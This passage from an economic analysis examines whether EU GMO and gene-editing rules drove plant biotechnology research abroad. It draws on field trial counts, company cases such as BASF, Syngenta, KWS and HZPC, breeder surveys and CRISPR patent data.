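The American column, taken from Fernandez-Cornejo and colleagues, shows how many permits and notifications the Department of Agriculture approved each year. The biggest American increase came before European trials declined, so the decline can't explain it. American trials rose from 612 in 1996 to 763 in 1997 and 1,071 in 1998, when Europeans were still filing about 250 notifications a year. As European trials declined in 1999 and 2000, American trials also fell, to 983 and then 925. They recovered in 2001 and peaked in 2002. From 1999 to 2002 they averaged 1,046 a year, slightly below the 1998 level.

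A company could have added European projects to its existing American permits without raising the number of permits, but it would have needed more land or more plants. The Department of Agriculture also records how many sites it authorises and how many gene constructs, which are different packages of an inserted gene and its control sequences. Over the four fiscal years after 1998, the average number of sites was about 1 percent below the 1998 figure, and the average number of constructs was about 15 percent below.

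We can still estimate a rough upper limit for the leakage rate by choosing the year most favourable to the relocation theory and attributing all of the American growth to Europe's rules. Between 1998 and 2002, annual notifications fell by 198 in Europe and rose by 123 in the United States. If we count a European notification as equal to an American one, the leakage rate is 123 divided by 198, or 62 percent. But each European notification covered 2.6 years of trials on average, so Europe lost the equivalent of about 515 American notifications, which lowers the rate to 24 percent. If we use the four-year average instead of the peak year, American notifications did not grow, and the estimate is zero.

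This limit assumes that American trials would have stayed at their 1998 level if Europe had carried on as before, which no one can check. If they would instead have fallen by 100 for unrelated reasons, European projects would have contributed 223 American trials in 2002, and the leakage rate would be 43 percent. But most of Europe's trials could have moved to the United States only if American testing had been about to shrink by well over a hundred trials a year just as European projects arrived to fill the gap.

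Trials may also have moved to countries other than the United States. Developers ran over 1,400 trials in Canada between 2002 and 2007, compared with just over 420 notifications in the EU and more than 6,800 in the United States. The Canadian figure includes plants bred without genetic engineering, because Canada regulates new traits regardless of how they were produced. Comparable yearly figures for Argentina, Brazil and China are hard to find. Lheureux and Menrad mention that trials were increasing in many countries in Asia, Africa and South America, but give no numbers. An estimate of leakage based only on American data would miss any trials that moved to these countries.

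The American count of releases is weak evidence on whether research moved there during the second European collapse. The count shows no shift, since releases fell from 871 in 2008 to 665 in 2012, but each permit came to cover far more work over roughly the same period. Authorised sites nearly doubled between the fiscal years 2005 and 2012, and authorised constructs rose from 3,042 to 469,202. Europe had fewer than about a hundred notifications a year left to lose, so research leaving Europe can't have caused much of that increase. But a few dozen European projects could have joined American permits in those years without noticeably changing the totals.

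Ricroch, Desachy and colleagues (2024) provide more direct evidence in *Worldwide study on field trials of biotechnological crops*. They surveyed researchers in over 55 countries, searched official databases and found 187 trials in 30 countries for 2022 and 2023. They also examined collaborations on 33 papers about field trials of gene-edited plants. Most collaborations were within a single country, and there was no general pattern of European laboratories moving their trials to more permissive countries. They conclude that most of these laboratories ran no trials or had not yet published the results.

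Thirty-three papers is a small sample, and companies often don't publish. Some trials have also moved abroad. France had its last GM trial in 2013, and Ricroch and colleagues report that French researchers and companies have since had to take trials to Britain or Argentina. But these cases seem to be exceptions, and as far as the records show, most of the trials missing from Europe were never run anywhere.

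### Which crops and traits disappeared

The theory in the previous section predicts that companies would keep working on crops with a world market and give up those that sell mainly in Europe. At first glance, the register appears to fit this prediction. Maize had 90 notifications in 1998 and had recovered to 81 in 2007. Many of the new ones were for variety registration, a late step before sale, and involved herbicide tolerance and insect resistance, which farmers abroad already used. Sugar beet, which had accounted for 16 percent of notifications between 1991 and 2001, with 52 in its best year, did not recover and then had about five in total up to 2007. Oilseed rape's share dropped from 21 percent to 3 percent. The number of plant species in European trials fell from 68 under the old directive to 31 under the new one.

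There is also a biological explanation. Beet and rape can cross with wild relatives that grow in Europe, so genes could escape from a trial into wild plants. Maize has no wild relatives there, and potatoes don't cross with theirs under field conditions. Regulators and opponents therefore had more reason to worry about beet and rape, which are also the crops that are vulnerable under the economic theory, so the register can't separate the two effects.

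American and Canadian records give some idea of what became of this work. Developers there ran 46 sugar beet trials between 2002 and 2007, far fewer than Europe had lost. One of the main applicants in the United States was Betaseed, a subsidiary of the German breeder KWS, and American farmers now grow herbicide-tolerant beet, so this looks like redirection. In 2003, EU researchers also listed fungus-resistant sunflowers among the crops likely to reach the market by 2012. But nobody notified a European trial of them in the next five years, and the United States had only about two. This is closer to suppression, unless the trait didn't work well enough.

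Traits provide a further test because EU law applies to all of them alike. Plant scientists distinguish input traits, which help the farmer, from output or quality traits, which change the harvest, such as its oil, starch or ripening. In the decade to 2001, quality traits made up 18 percent of the traits in European notifications, and their share had been falling since 1995. Between 2001 and 2007, their share was 12 percent.

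The share of field trials that tested quality traits began to fall three years before the EU stopped approving products, so the moratorium can't have started the decline. Lheureux and Menrad also point to a similar decline in the United States, where the rules were lighter. Quality traits are often harder to engineer, and keeping a special crop apart from the ordinary harvest costs money. The first GM food crop on the American market was a tomato that stayed firm while it ripened on the vine. Its makers withdrew it because of problems with harvesting and marketing. In Europe, the departure of public researchers also reduced the share, because they had tested quality traits more often than companies did.

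After 2002, however, the two continents diverged. Product quality made up about a fifth of the traits in American trials between 2002 and 2007, as much as insect resistance. European law may have contributed to this difference even if it didn't cause the earlier decline.

In UC Davis' *Regulatory Woes Blocked Flow of Agbiotech Innovations*, David Zilberman, an economist and co-author of a study on these innovations, links the fall in quality traits most closely to the European halt in 1998 and its repercussions for regulators in other countries. If he is right, EU law helped cause the decline on both sides of the Atlantic, so a decline in both places doesn't rule it out as a cause. The Council for Biotechnology Information, an industry body, paid for part of the study. Zilberman's account could explain why quality traits stayed rare for some years after 1998, but it fits poorly with a European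 decline that began in 1995.

The widest gap was in molecular farming, the use of plants to make medicines and other health products. Europeans notified 16 such trials between 1991 and 2001. In the United States, permits issued from 1991 to mid-2002 covered 315, most of them after 1998. European laboratories were interested in molecular farming, which was involved in 11 percent of their GM plant projects. Lheureux and Menrad think the European work was too early-stage for field trials. Companies could also easily have run their trials in the United States, because medicines are valuable enough to ship anywhere.

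### Laboratories, plot sizes and unrecorded trials

The number of field trials is a poor measure of laboratory research, which needs no notification, as molecular farming shows. Ricroch and colleagues found eleven countries where researchers worked on biotech plants but ran no field trials. In Italy, for example, some research on tomatoes, olives and grapevines went on while there were no trials.

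Trials also vary widely in size. Zimny found that a quarter of the 101 experiments notified between 2013 and 2022 had plots smaller than 650 square metres. Two others, in Spain and Sweden, were to cover 1,839 and 1,500 hectares, yet each trial counts as one notification. Without the dozen largest, the average plot was 0.4 hectares, which is enough for testing whether a trait works outdoors but too small for a breeder who needs to cross and select thousands of plants. European consent also applies only to the plant line named in the application, so a breeder who produces a new line during the trial may need further permission to grow it.

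Not every notification led to a trial. Authorities had approved 680 of the 915 notifications that Zimny counted since 2002. Even approved trials sometimes didn't happen, such as one of a herbicide-tolerant oilseed rape that British authorities cleared in 2003. Lheureux and Menrad assumed that applicants carried out every trial they notified, so their figures probably overstate how much testing took place in the 1990s.

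Lighter rules can also reduce the number of recorded trials. When a government exempts a gene-edited plant from its GMO rules, developers can test it without reporting the trial, so it never enters a public database. Ricroch and colleagues found that edited plants made up 12 percent of the trials they could trace worldwide, and they consider this an underestimate because American data are incomplete. European companies could therefore have moved gene-editing trials to the United States after the 2018 court ruling without those trials appearing in American records.

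## What companies did and what they reported

Companies usually announce when they close a laboratory or open one abroad, so their announcements can reveal moves that don't appear in trial registers. The fullest record is for BASF, a German chemical company that moved the headquarters of its plant biotechnology business to North Carolina in 2012.

### BASF in 2012

PotatoPro's *BASF stops development of GM Potatoes* (2012) reproduces the company's statement of 16 January. BASF planned to move the headquarters of its subsidiary BASF Plant Science from Limburgerhof, in south-western Germany, to a science park near Raleigh. Limburgerhof had 157 plant science staff and would keep 11 posts, some of them for dealing with European regulators. BASF would also close two smaller sites, one in Gatersleben, eastern Germany, with 57 staff, and one in Svalöv, Sweden, with six.

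BASF also stopped developing every product meant only for European fields. These were three potatoes with starch altered for industrial use (Amflora, Amadea and Modena), a blight-resistant potato (Fortuna), a starch potato with the same resistance, and a wheat resistant to a fungal disease. At first it kept the potatoes' approval applications going in case the market improved.

BASF kept two research centres in Europe, Metanomics in Berlin and CropDesign in Ghent, and promised to strengthen them. Peter Eckes, who ran the subsidiary, explained that both cities had world-class universities and institutes, even though conditions for growing GM crops in Europe were poor. Scientists at the centres would keep looking for useful genes. The company's main projects were higher-yielding and drought-tolerant crops, many of them developed with Monsanto for American farmers.

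BASF's job figures suggest that about half of the posts it planned to transfer left Europe. The company planned to move 123 posts from the two German sites to its other plant science sites, chiefly Raleigh, and to cut another 78. It put the total loss in Europe at 140. If all 78 cuts fell in Europe, the other 62 lost posts were transfers out of the continent, and the remaining 61 transfers stayed within it. This fits Deutsche Welle's *Giving in?* (2012), which reported that some of the jobs would go to Berlin and Belgium. However, an EU database entry, Eurofound's *BASF Plant Biotechnology, Offshoring/Delocalisation in Germany* (2012), classes the whole case as offshoring to the United States, with 200 planned job losses.

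BASF gave as its reason a lack of acceptance among "the majority of consumers, farmers and politicians". In ISAAA's *BASF European Operations to Move to U.S* (2012), Eckes blamed both the social and political climate and "the regulatory conditions". BASF had waited 13 years for the EU to approve its Amflora potato and had to keep the potato's test sites in Germany under constant guard.

BASF carried out much of the plan. In February 2012 BASF (2012) announced a $33 million investment in research buildings at the North Carolina site, where it had employed plant scientists since 1998. A year later BASF (2013) also dropped the approval applications for Fortuna, Amadea and Modena because of regulatory uncertainty and threats to destroy its fields. By 2015 the headquarters were near Raleigh, and BASF was spending about €150 million a year on plant biotechnology.

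But BASF seems to have kept some plant biotechnology research at Limburgerhof. Its research on fungus-resistant soybeans was still there in January 2013, and the company based a new project on fungus-resistant maize in North Carolina on that work. In 2016 BASF still listed Limburgerhof among its plant biotechnology research sites.

That list comes from a much larger round of cuts, in which BASF decided to eliminate about 350 of its roughly 700 posts in plant biotechnology research, including 180 in Europe and 140 in North America (BASF, 2016). The company shrank its Berlin, Ghent, Limburgerhof and North Carolina sites. It also dropped projects it considered extremely difficult technically, including the fungus-resistant maize it had started in North Carolina three years earlier.

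In 2016, four years after its supposed departure, BASF still had at least 180 plant biotechnology posts in Europe to cut. Europe lost more posts that year, when the company blamed technical difficulty, than in 2012, when it blamed European attitudes. It would therefore be badly wrong to attribute the whole fall in BASF's European staff between 2011 and 2017 to regulation.

BASF's decision therefore had all three outcomes. The company relocated the headquarters and about 60 posts. The laboratories in Ghent and Berlin, and the soybean researchers in Limburgerhof, are examples of redirection, since they worked in Europe on crops for farmers elsewhere. The potatoes and wheat are examples of suppression, which the theory predicts for crops with a mainly European market.

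Research that regulation suppresses can later resume. Seed World's *Project Opportunity Tests CRISPR-Enhanced Potatoes in Sweden and Denmark* (2025) describes field trials that a group of 12 European partners from the potato starch industry ran in the two countries in 2025. The group had used CRISPR to make starch potatoes resistant to late blight, and it tested them while gene-edited plants were still under full GMO law. Late blight resistance, the trait that BASF abandoned, thus returned to European fields after 13 years, this time from other developers using a different technique.

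### Syngenta and Monsanto

Syngenta, an Anglo-Swiss seed and pesticide company, made a similar move in 2004, eight years before BASF. It ended GM crop research at Jealott's Hill, its research centre west of London, and transferred the work to North Carolina. About 130 of the site's 900 jobs went, according to *Syngenta to end biotech crop research in the UK* (Hirschler, 2004). Senior academics told Times Higher Education that this was the final nail in the coffin for British GM research (*Last biotech moves GM research to US*).

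Syngenta gave a different explanation for the move. Davies's *Syngenta plans to transfer GM research to the US* reported that about two-thirds of the company's biotechnology research was already in North Carolina. A spokesman said that the company needed to develop its crops where it would sell them and register them with regulators, which mainly meant North America. He denied that British hostility to GM crops, or the difficulty of running trials in Britain, had been a significant reason.

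We can't fully check that denial. GMWatch's *Syngenta flees Europe altogether* (2004) describes how Syngenta gave up trials of fungus-resistant wheat in Germany after opponents repeatedly destroyed them. But the spokesman's reason makes economic sense, because breeders work more easily near their trial plots. European rules could still have contributed indirectly, since they are one reason the market was in America.

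The move appears to have happened as announced. According to the same article, Jealott's Hill was working only with conventional techniques by the end of 2004. Syngenta (2011) later announced a $71 million expansion of its biotechnology laboratories and greenhouses in North Carolina. This is the clearest relocation among the large companies, but the British site did not decline. Syngenta put $15 million into a new biology building there for its pesticide business, and a company presentation by Rich Dale, with sales figures for 2018, lists Jealott's Hill as Syngenta's largest research site, with about 800 scientists.

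In a separate German case, Syngenta and BASF each tried to develop a fungus-resistant wheat for Europe and gave up. Vandalism was the immediate cause, at least for Syngenta's trials.

In July 2013, the American seed company Monsanto said it would withdraw all its pending applications to grow new GM crops in the EU: five for maize, one for soybean and one for sugar beet (Dunmore 2013, *Monsanto to withdraw EU approval requests for new GMO crops*). The decision concerned sales more than research. Monsanto saw no commercial prospects for the crops there. It kept its application to renew the approval of MON810 maize and continued to seek permission to import GM harvests from the Americas.

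Monsanto did follow through, and Testbiotech's *Monsanto starts to withdraw EU applications for cultivation of genetically engineered plants* records the first withdrawals. It suggests that the company lost little by withdrawing because weeds and insects in the United States had already adapted to some of the crops. A year later Monsanto and its competitor Pioneer withdrew four more applications, leaving nine, according to Testbiotech's *Monsanto and Pioneer withdraw another four applications* (2014).

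No laboratory moved as a result. Monsanto had developed these crops for American farmers, who could go on growing them. In a statement quoted in All About Feed's *Monsanto to withdraw GM applications claiming EU too negative* (2013), the company described the EU as "effectively a conventional seed market". It would sell Europeans ordinary seed and spend its approval budget on import approvals. Redirection is the closest of the three labels, although the company mainly redirected its sales effort.

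Dunmore's report on Monsanto also says, incorrectly, that the German company BASF had moved all its European GMO research to the United States the year before. BASF was still running laboratories in Ghent, Berlin and Limburgerhof at the time.

### After the 2018 ruling

Within weeks of the Court of Justice's July 2018 ruling on gene editing, the press reported that two European breeders were planning to move research abroad. Both had considered or built up research in the United States before the ruling.

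In October 2018 *Resource*, the magazine of Wageningen University in the Netherlands, quoted the head of cereals at the German breeder KWS as saying that the company would move part of its research and development to the United States. KWS's official statement, *After the ECJ ruling* (2018), was more cautious. The company wrote that it would not cut back its work with CRISPR but would "adapt individual aspects" and focus on crops and markets in regions with lower hurdles. KWS had gene-editing projects at its headquarters in Einbeck and at a research centre in St. Louis, Missouri.

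The St. Louis centre can't have been a response to the ruling, because KWS (2025) dates the choice of city to 2014. The company says it chose St. Louis for its central location and the many plant scientists and biotechnology companies nearby. It was also expanding at home, spending about €9 million on a new building in Einbeck compared with about €5 million in St. Louis, according to AgroPages' *KWS to Expand Research Activities* (2014). European law may still have played some part, because KWS founded the American centre specifically to work on methods such as gene editing, whose legal status in Europe was then unclear.

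When the EU relaxed its rules for many gene-edited plants in June 2026, KWS (2026) welcomed the change. It said its gene editing had until then been "confined to research activities" and that product development, including the first field trials, could now begin. So in the eight years after the company announced a focus on more permissive markets, it seems not to have taken any edited plant to a field trial, even in America. It also kept investing in Europe. KWS's *Foresight is our daily business* reports a new vegetable research centre in the Netherlands, opened in June 2025, and total research spending of €349 million a year, up from €190 million before the ruling.

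KWS had announced redirection, but the main result was delay. Its laboratory work continued on both continents and its edited crops waited.

Before the Court ruled, HZPC, the largest Dutch trader in seed potatoes, warned that without new legislation it would strongly consider moving some research from the village of Metslawier in the Netherlands to the United States. The warning appeared in its 2016/17 annual report, summarised in Akkerwijzer's *HZPC*. After the ruling, HZPC's director, Gerard Backx, said that the company would have to move some of its research outside Europe and that this would benefit only growers elsewhere.

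HZPC decided to move its field tests of gene-edited potatoes to Canada, according to Research Professional News' *Breaking the deadlock* (2019). Trade journals wrote, too broadly, that the company was relocating its CRISPR research. Field trials are the type of work most likely to move, based on the economic reasoning. The decision doesn't prove that HZPC planted anything in Canada.

Other breeders chose not to develop varieties with CRISPR. Rijk Zwaan, a Dutch vegetable breeder, told Resource that it would continue to use CRISPR only in research. Vegetable breeders often lose little by doing this. They can use CRISPR to find out which gene matters, then produce the same trait by ordinary breeding, which is relatively easy because most vegetables have simple genomes. The improved vegetable may still reach the shops, though not as a gene-edited variety.

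A recruiter for a breeding company, who spoke anonymously, said that research could be done anywhere, including Europe, but that the industry took development to other countries. Outsiders didn't notice, the recruiter added, because the companies already had centres on several continents and only had to shift their budgets. If so, some relocation would not show up in company announcements. The claim is plausible, but KWS had this kind of network and still held its edited crops back.

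The ruling also affected a project whose crops would be grown outside Europe. MusaRadix, a spin-out from the Flemish research institute VIB, was using gene editing to protect African bananas against two fungal diseases. European Biotechnology's *CJEU ruling triggers exodus of EU plant research* reports that MusaRadix lost €1 million in venture capital and a commercial partner. The African farmers involved export most of their harvest to Europe, where the bananas would need GMO approval, at an extra cost of at least €20 million. Moving the laboratory would not have avoided that cost. The developers said they would carry on, but the setback could have ended the project.

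The cases can be classified as follows:

| Company | What moved or stopped | What stayed in Europe | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Syngenta, 2004 | GM research in Britain, 130 jobs | Pesticide research | Relocation |
| Syngenta, by 2004 | Trials of fungus-resistant wheat in Germany | – | Suppression |
| BASF, 2012 | Headquarters and about 60 posts | Some regulatory staff | Relocation |
| BASF, 2012 | No move; work on crops for other markets | Ghent, Berlin and soybean research | Redirection |
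| BASF, 2012–13 | Potatoes and wheat for Europe | – | Suppression |
| Monsanto, 2013 | Seven applications for cultivation | MON810, imports, conventional seed | Redirection, mainly of sales |
| KWS, 2018 | Edited crops, until 2026 | Gene-editing research | Redirection announced; in practice temporary suppression |
| HZPC, 2018 | Field tests of edited potatoes, to Canada | Other research | Relocation of trials, completion unconfirmed |
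| Rijk Zwaan, 2018 | Edited vegetable varieties | CRISPR as a research tool | Suppression of products |
| MusaRadix, 2018 | €1 million in funding and a partner | The project, with less money | Partial suppression |

These cases are a biased sample. Projects that never started don't get into the newspapers, so the list probably understates suppression. It may also overstate relocation, because a company that wants a law changed has a reason to threaten to leave. In a May 2019 interview republished in Genetic Literacy Project's *Plant breeders will move CRISPR gene-editing programs out of EU* (2019), Garlich von Essen, head of the European Seed Association, said that "a number of breeding companies" had promised to relocate their gene-editing programmes and that others would follow. A survey of Dutch breeders three months earlier had covered the ruling's effects more systematically.

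### What the surveys found

Dutch companies account for about 40 percent of the world's traded vegetable seed and 60 percent of its traded seed potatoes, so if the ruling drove breeders away, the effect should have been visible in the Netherlands. In February 2019, Wesseler and colleagues sent an online questionnaire to 72 Dutch companies in the sector's trade association, and 33 replied. Of these, 23 (about 70 percent) agreed that the ruling had harmed their investment in CRISPR. About 61 percent agreed that it had made them less competitive, and 24 percent disagreed.

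The questionnaire measured whether companies agreed with statements but not how much money was involved, so a company that had put off one small project could give the same answer as one that had closed its whole programme. Only 45 percent of respondents said that CRISPR played an important role in developing their products, so some of the reported harm must concern investment that was minor or had not yet begun.

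Three of the 33 companies said they were moving research out of the EU. Two were among the five companies whose main market was outside the EU, and the third was among the other 28. The difference is in the direction economic theory predicts, but Wesseler and colleagues are generalising from two companies when they conclude that companies with markets outside the EU intend to move their research.

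The answers also varied by crop. Vegetable breeders reported the most harm to their investment, which is hard to reconcile with Resource's report that vegetable companies accepted the ruling fairly calmly. Potato breeders, on average, did not think the ruling hurt their competitiveness, so HZPC's reaction was not typical of its sector. Almost all the potato breeders in the sample sold mainly within the EU, where their rivals faced the same rules. One company with fewer than ten employees expected to benefit slightly, because it couldn't afford the new techniques and its competitors now couldn't use them either.

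Euroseeds, formerly the European Seed Association, ran a larger survey of 62 breeding companies between January and May 2020. Jorasch (2020) published the results in *Potential, Challenges, and Threats for the Application of New Breeding Techniques*. Over 90 percent of the association's direct members in research and breeding took part. Another 29 companies took part through national associations, but Jorasch doesn't report how many companies invited that way declined.

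After the ruling, about 40 percent of the small and medium-sized companies and 33 percent of the large ones had stopped or reduced their work on gene editing and related techniques. About half of the small and medium-sized companies had kept at least some projects at the same level. Companies could give several answers, so the same company might have cut one project and continued another. Jorasch says work continued because many companies use gene editing to discover what genes do, which doesn't produce a plant for sale and so largely falls outside the approval rules.

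All of the large companies had shifted the focus of their product development to markets outside the EU, compared with about 20 percent of the others. But large companies made up only 10 percent of the sample, or about six companies, and the 33 percent of them that cut back were about two. About 11 of the other companies shifted their focus, nearly twice as many as the large ones, though with much smaller research budgets.

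This is evidence of redirection. In discussing the results, however, Jorasch writes that it is mainly the bigger companies that "have moved activities outside the EU", which would be relocation. Some companies mentioned research abroad in their comments, but the percentages refer to a change of target market. Jorasch also cites the Dutch survey as confirmation, so part of the support comes from the same two companies.

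The companies may have exaggerated. Jorasch managed advocacy on plant breeding innovation at Euroseeds, and discloses the connection. The association ran the survey to supply data to the European Commission, which was then studying whether the law on gene editing should change, and the companies stood to gain if it did. All the large companies, 86 percent of the medium-sized ones and nearly 70 percent of the small ones said they would invest in gene editing, or invest more, if the law treated gene-edited plants as conventional, but saying so did not commit them to doing it.

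Jorasch writes that moving research or changing target markets was not an option for most small and medium-sized companies, because they sold mainly in Europe. Their realistic choices were to continue research, wait or stop. The association's bias makes this finding more credible, because an association trying to show how much damage the law was doing would have preferred to report that companies were leaving in large numbers.

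The Commission did its own survey of companies and public research bodies in 2003, during the moratorium. Of those that answered, 39 percent had cancelled a GM research project. CORDIS reported that legal uncertainty was the main reason, named by about 22 percent of respondents, ahead of low public acceptance and an uncertain market. Legal uncertainty was the main reason for more than half of the cancellations if "respondents" means everyone who answered, but for only about a fifth if it means those that had cancelled a project.

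The 39 percent figure also needs a baseline, because companies regularly drop research projects under any law. When BASF gave up its European potatoes in January 2013, it also ended an American project on more nutritious maize, closing six field sites and cutting about 40 jobs. A 2003 survey of American developers would also have found some cancellations, though perhaps fewer than in Europe.

The 2003 survey's organisers saw many GM plants in development and predicted a surge in European field trials once the new rules on labelling and traceability were in place. Trials partly recovered, but applications in 2007 were still less than half their 1997 peak.

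Scientists, like companies, were pessimistic after the 2018 ruling. A German association that promotes plant biotechnology, the Wissenschaftlerkreis Grüne Gentechnik, surveyed 197 researchers across the EU. According to European Biotechnology, nearly 74 percent expected the ruling to reduce public and private funding for new breeding methods. These expectations about funding do not show that researchers were leaving, although the magazine's headline announced an "exodus". Ernst van den Ende, who directed plant sciences at Wageningen, told Resource in October 2018 that a few companies had already withdrawn CRISPR research they had commissioned from the university, but he would not name them or give a sum.

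Only 53 percent of the researchers wanted the law changed, and 25 percent were opposed. The opponents feared that reopening the law would block new breeding techniques for another 20 years, so their opposition does not necessarily mean they were content with the ruling.

Dutch breeders were more hopeful, which may explain why so few of them moved. About 61 percent expected the EU to regulate methods such as CRISPR less strictly within five years. A company that believes this has good reason to keep its laboratory running and delay its products, since moving is expensive and the rule may not last. Research Professional News found that many Dutch companies were staying for that reason at the end of 2019. In the Euroseeds survey, between 33 and 45 percent of companies, depending on their size, had postponed launching a product because of regulation.

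The wait for new rules lasted more than seven years after the Dutch survey. Jorasch had warned that the delay would favour large companies, which could develop edited crops abroad and bring them to Europe as soon as the law changed. KWS, with sales of over €1 billion and a gene-editing centre in St. Louis, was well placed to do that, but in 2026 it was still preparing its first field trials.

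## Patents, publications and the movement of scientists

Europe lost most of its field trials, and several companies stopped developing GM crops for European farmers. Laboratory research is harder to track, because it needs no trial permit and companies can quietly move it between sites. Patents and academic papers can help show where it was done, since they usually list an address for each inventor or author.

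### Europe's share of CRISPR patents

A patent family is the group of applications that protect one invention in different countries. Martin-Laffon, Kuntz and Ricroch (2019), in *Worldwide CRISPR patent landscape shows strong geographical biases*, compiled the families that involved CRISPR and sorted them by use. They found 2,072, of which 872 came from the United States and 858 from China. Wesseler and colleagues used the survey to give the EU's share in each field:

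| Field | EU share | Families from the EU | Families worldwide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial | 12.0% | 23 | 192 |
| Technical improvements to CRISPR | 7.2% | 76 | 1,052 |
| Agricultural | 4.8% | 18 | 374 |
| Medical | 3.1% | 19 | 614 |

Wesseler and colleagues report 7.7 percent for technical improvements, but 76 out of 1,052 is 7.2 percent. Ricroch, Martin-Laffon and Kuntz (2019), summarizing the survey, count only 942 technical families, which would make the share 8.1 percent. Europe is far behind on any of these figures.

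Wesseler and colleagues see some evidence here that the effects of strict crop rules spilled over into medicine and other fields. The survey goes further, stating that it "would be a delusion" to ignore the harm that Europe's GMO bans have done to its biotechnology, including health research. Such a spillover is possible because investors may avoid a technology they associate with political trouble, and a plant laboratory that never opens can't invent tools that medical researchers would also use.

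But the EU's share is lowest in medicine, which crop rules don't govern. If those rules were the main cause of the EU's low share, we would expect the share to be lowest in agriculture. Outside agriculture, the EU had 118 of 1,858 patent families, or 6.4 percent. At that rate it would have had 24 agricultural families instead of 18, and a shortfall of six could easily be due to chance. A general European weakness in CRISPR could therefore explain most of the agricultural gap.

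The choice of benchmark matters, though. At the medical rate we would expect only 12 agricultural families, so Europe did better in farming than in medicine. At the industrial rate we would expect 45. Industrial biotechnology mostly uses microbes in closed tanks, which the rules on release don't cover, so Europe's better share there is consistent with those rules having done harm. It is also consistent with Europe's strong enzyme industry.

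European GMO law does affect medicine in one way, because hospitals have generally needed consent under it, as well as the usual clinical trial approval, to test gene therapies made with a modified virus. This might have discouraged some medical research, but companies normally file patents years before such a trial.

The survey was also published too early to measure the effect of the European court ruling on gene editing. Patent offices publish applications about 18 months after filing, so a survey published in June 2019 could include almost none filed after the ruling in July 2018. Breeders had already been unsure of the law for years before the ruling, which may have held some of them back. Europe's share also fell partly because Chinese filings grew, and it would have fallen even if European laboratories had filed as many patents as before. China overtook the United States in yearly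 filings in 2016, which the survey attributes to massive Chinese investment in biotechnology.

### Where inventors file, and why

*CRISPR Technology 2025*, a newer study for the Swiss patent office (Modder and Palazzoli, 2025), covers the years after the ruling. It found about 23,700 CRISPR patent families in data up to the end of 2024. Just over half were first filed in China and 36 percent in the United States. The European Patent Office and the EU countries listed in the study together accounted for about 3.4 percent.

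Their figures also show that the place of filing can be a poor guide to the place of research. Inventors first filed 21 CRISPR patent families in Germany and 22 in Luxembourg, though Germany has far more biotechnology. German companies often apply directly to the European Patent Office, which covers many countries at once. Other Europeans file first in the United States, as the University of Vienna did with the University of California for the original CRISPR invention.

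Chinese filing habits distort the comparison even more. Chinese applicants had extended only 8.3 percent of their CRISPR patent families to other countries. Patents filed in one country are cheaper, and their owners may not expect them to be worth much abroad. Leaving out the families that exist only in China raises Europe's share from 3.4 to 6.4 percent.

Modder and Palazzoli found 1,852 patent families on CRISPR-modified plants, not counting those filed only in China. The European Patent Office, the Netherlands and Luxembourg received 121 of the first filings, or 6.5 percent, and a few more may have come from EU countries that the study doesn't list separately. Europe's share is about the same for plants as for CRISPR in general, even though most of these patent families date from after the ruling. GMO law could still have held back every field equally, but it's hard to see why it would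 harm cancer research as much as plant breeding.

Patents are more informative about the European market. Among CRISPR patent families, excluding those filed only in China, applicants sought European protection for about 42 percent overall but only 34 percent of those on plants. The plant share fell from 49 percent for families first filed in 2015–17, before the ruling, to 35 percent for those first filed in 2019–20, after it. We would expect this pattern from a strict market-access rule, because inventors would have less reason to pay for a European patent on a crop that nobody could sell in Europe.

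The difference may have other causes. European patent law doesn't allow patents on individual plant varieties, whereas American law does. The growth in plant filings also came partly from a few companies focused on America. Limagrain, a French seed cooperative, has one of the largest collections of these patents outside China, but a much smaller one in Europe. Modder and Palazzoli suggest that it may be more interested in North American markets or wary of EU regulation. By contrast, KWS, the German breeder that kept its edited crops in the laboratory until 2026, has a relatively large collection in Europe. If Limagrain did the work behind its patents in France, this would be redirection, but a patent's owner and laboratory can be in different countries, so the totals don't show where the research was done.

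Patent counts also leave out much of what breeders do. A European breeder can protect a new variety with plant breeders' rights, which, unlike many patents, let competitors use the variety to breed others. According to Wesseler and colleagues, the Dutch seed sector accounts for 60 percent of applications for these rights, yet inventors first filed only 14 of the plant CRISPR patent families in the Netherlands. Companies can also keep their methods secret, and vegetable breeders who use CRISPR only as a research tool may have no reason to disclose it.

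### Published research

Academic researchers have the opposite incentive, since their careers depend on publishing. *Use of CRISPR systems in plant genome editing* (Ricroch, Clairand and Harwood, 2017) reviews 52 papers from 2014 to mid-2017 that used CRISPR on plants with a practical application in mind. Chinese teams wrote 22 of them, American teams 10, European teams 9, Japanese teams 4 and Israeli teams 2. Five other countries had one each.

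The reviewers suggest that uncertainty about European law may have held back work towards commercial products. But the count of papers, nine for Europe and ten for the United States, is little evidence that Europe was behind. The gap in patents is much wider. The United States had about seven times as many first filings on CRISPR-modified plants as Europe, even with Britain included in Europe's total, as it is in the count of papers.

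The two counts cover different years, and 52 papers is a small sample. Still, the contrast fits what breeders reported after the ruling: many kept using gene editing to learn what genes do but held back products. European plant science seems to have kept its standing better than European product development. We can't be confident that this is true of basic research, because the reviewers selected papers on crop improvement and left out most of the work on how plants function.

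A gap between papers and patents could have causes other than GMO law. Since the 1990s economists have argued about a "European paradox", the idea that Europe produces strong science but turns too little of it into products. People have made that complaint about electronics and software, which have nothing like GMO law. To blame GMO law for the whole gap, we would need to know that the gap was wider in plant science than in other fields.

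The papers contain a subtler sign that regulation affected research. After editing a plant, scientists can breed out the foreign DNA that carried the CRISPR tool into it. This was a particular focus of the Chinese and European teams' work, but of only one of the American papers. Ricroch and colleagues think differences in GMO rules and in intellectual property are the likely reasons. European scientists had good reason to hope that GMO law would not cover a plant without foreign DNA, but the Court of Justice ruled the following year that it did.

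### The missing quality traits

Patents and papers can show whether Europe fell behind other places, but they may not show whether European rules suppressed research worldwide. If the rules made a product unprofitable everywhere, research on it would decline in America too, and Europe's share could stay the same.

The clearest candidates are quality traits, which change the harvested product itself. In a 2009 study, Gregory Graff, David Zilberman and Alan Bennett traced the history of 558 such innovations. According to UC Davis, where Graff did the research, many of the breakthroughs in flower colour and fruit ripening came in the 1980s. Innovation levelled off around 1998 and then declined, although people in the field had expected more of it in the 1990s as the first products reached the market.

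Zilberman's explanation, which points to the European halt in approvals and its effect on other regulators, makes economic sense for a crop that needs sales in several markets to recover its costs. Suppose a soybean with healthier oil would be worth €8 million at launch in Europe and €12 million elsewhere. Research costs €10 million, approval costs €1 million in each of the two markets, and the launch is two years away. At the 8 percent return used earlier, the project would be worth about €5 million to the company after costs. If Europe stops approving GM crops, the company saves €1 million on approval but loses the European sales, which turns the gain into a loss of about €0.7 million. The company therefore drops the project, and American shoppers don't get the oil either.

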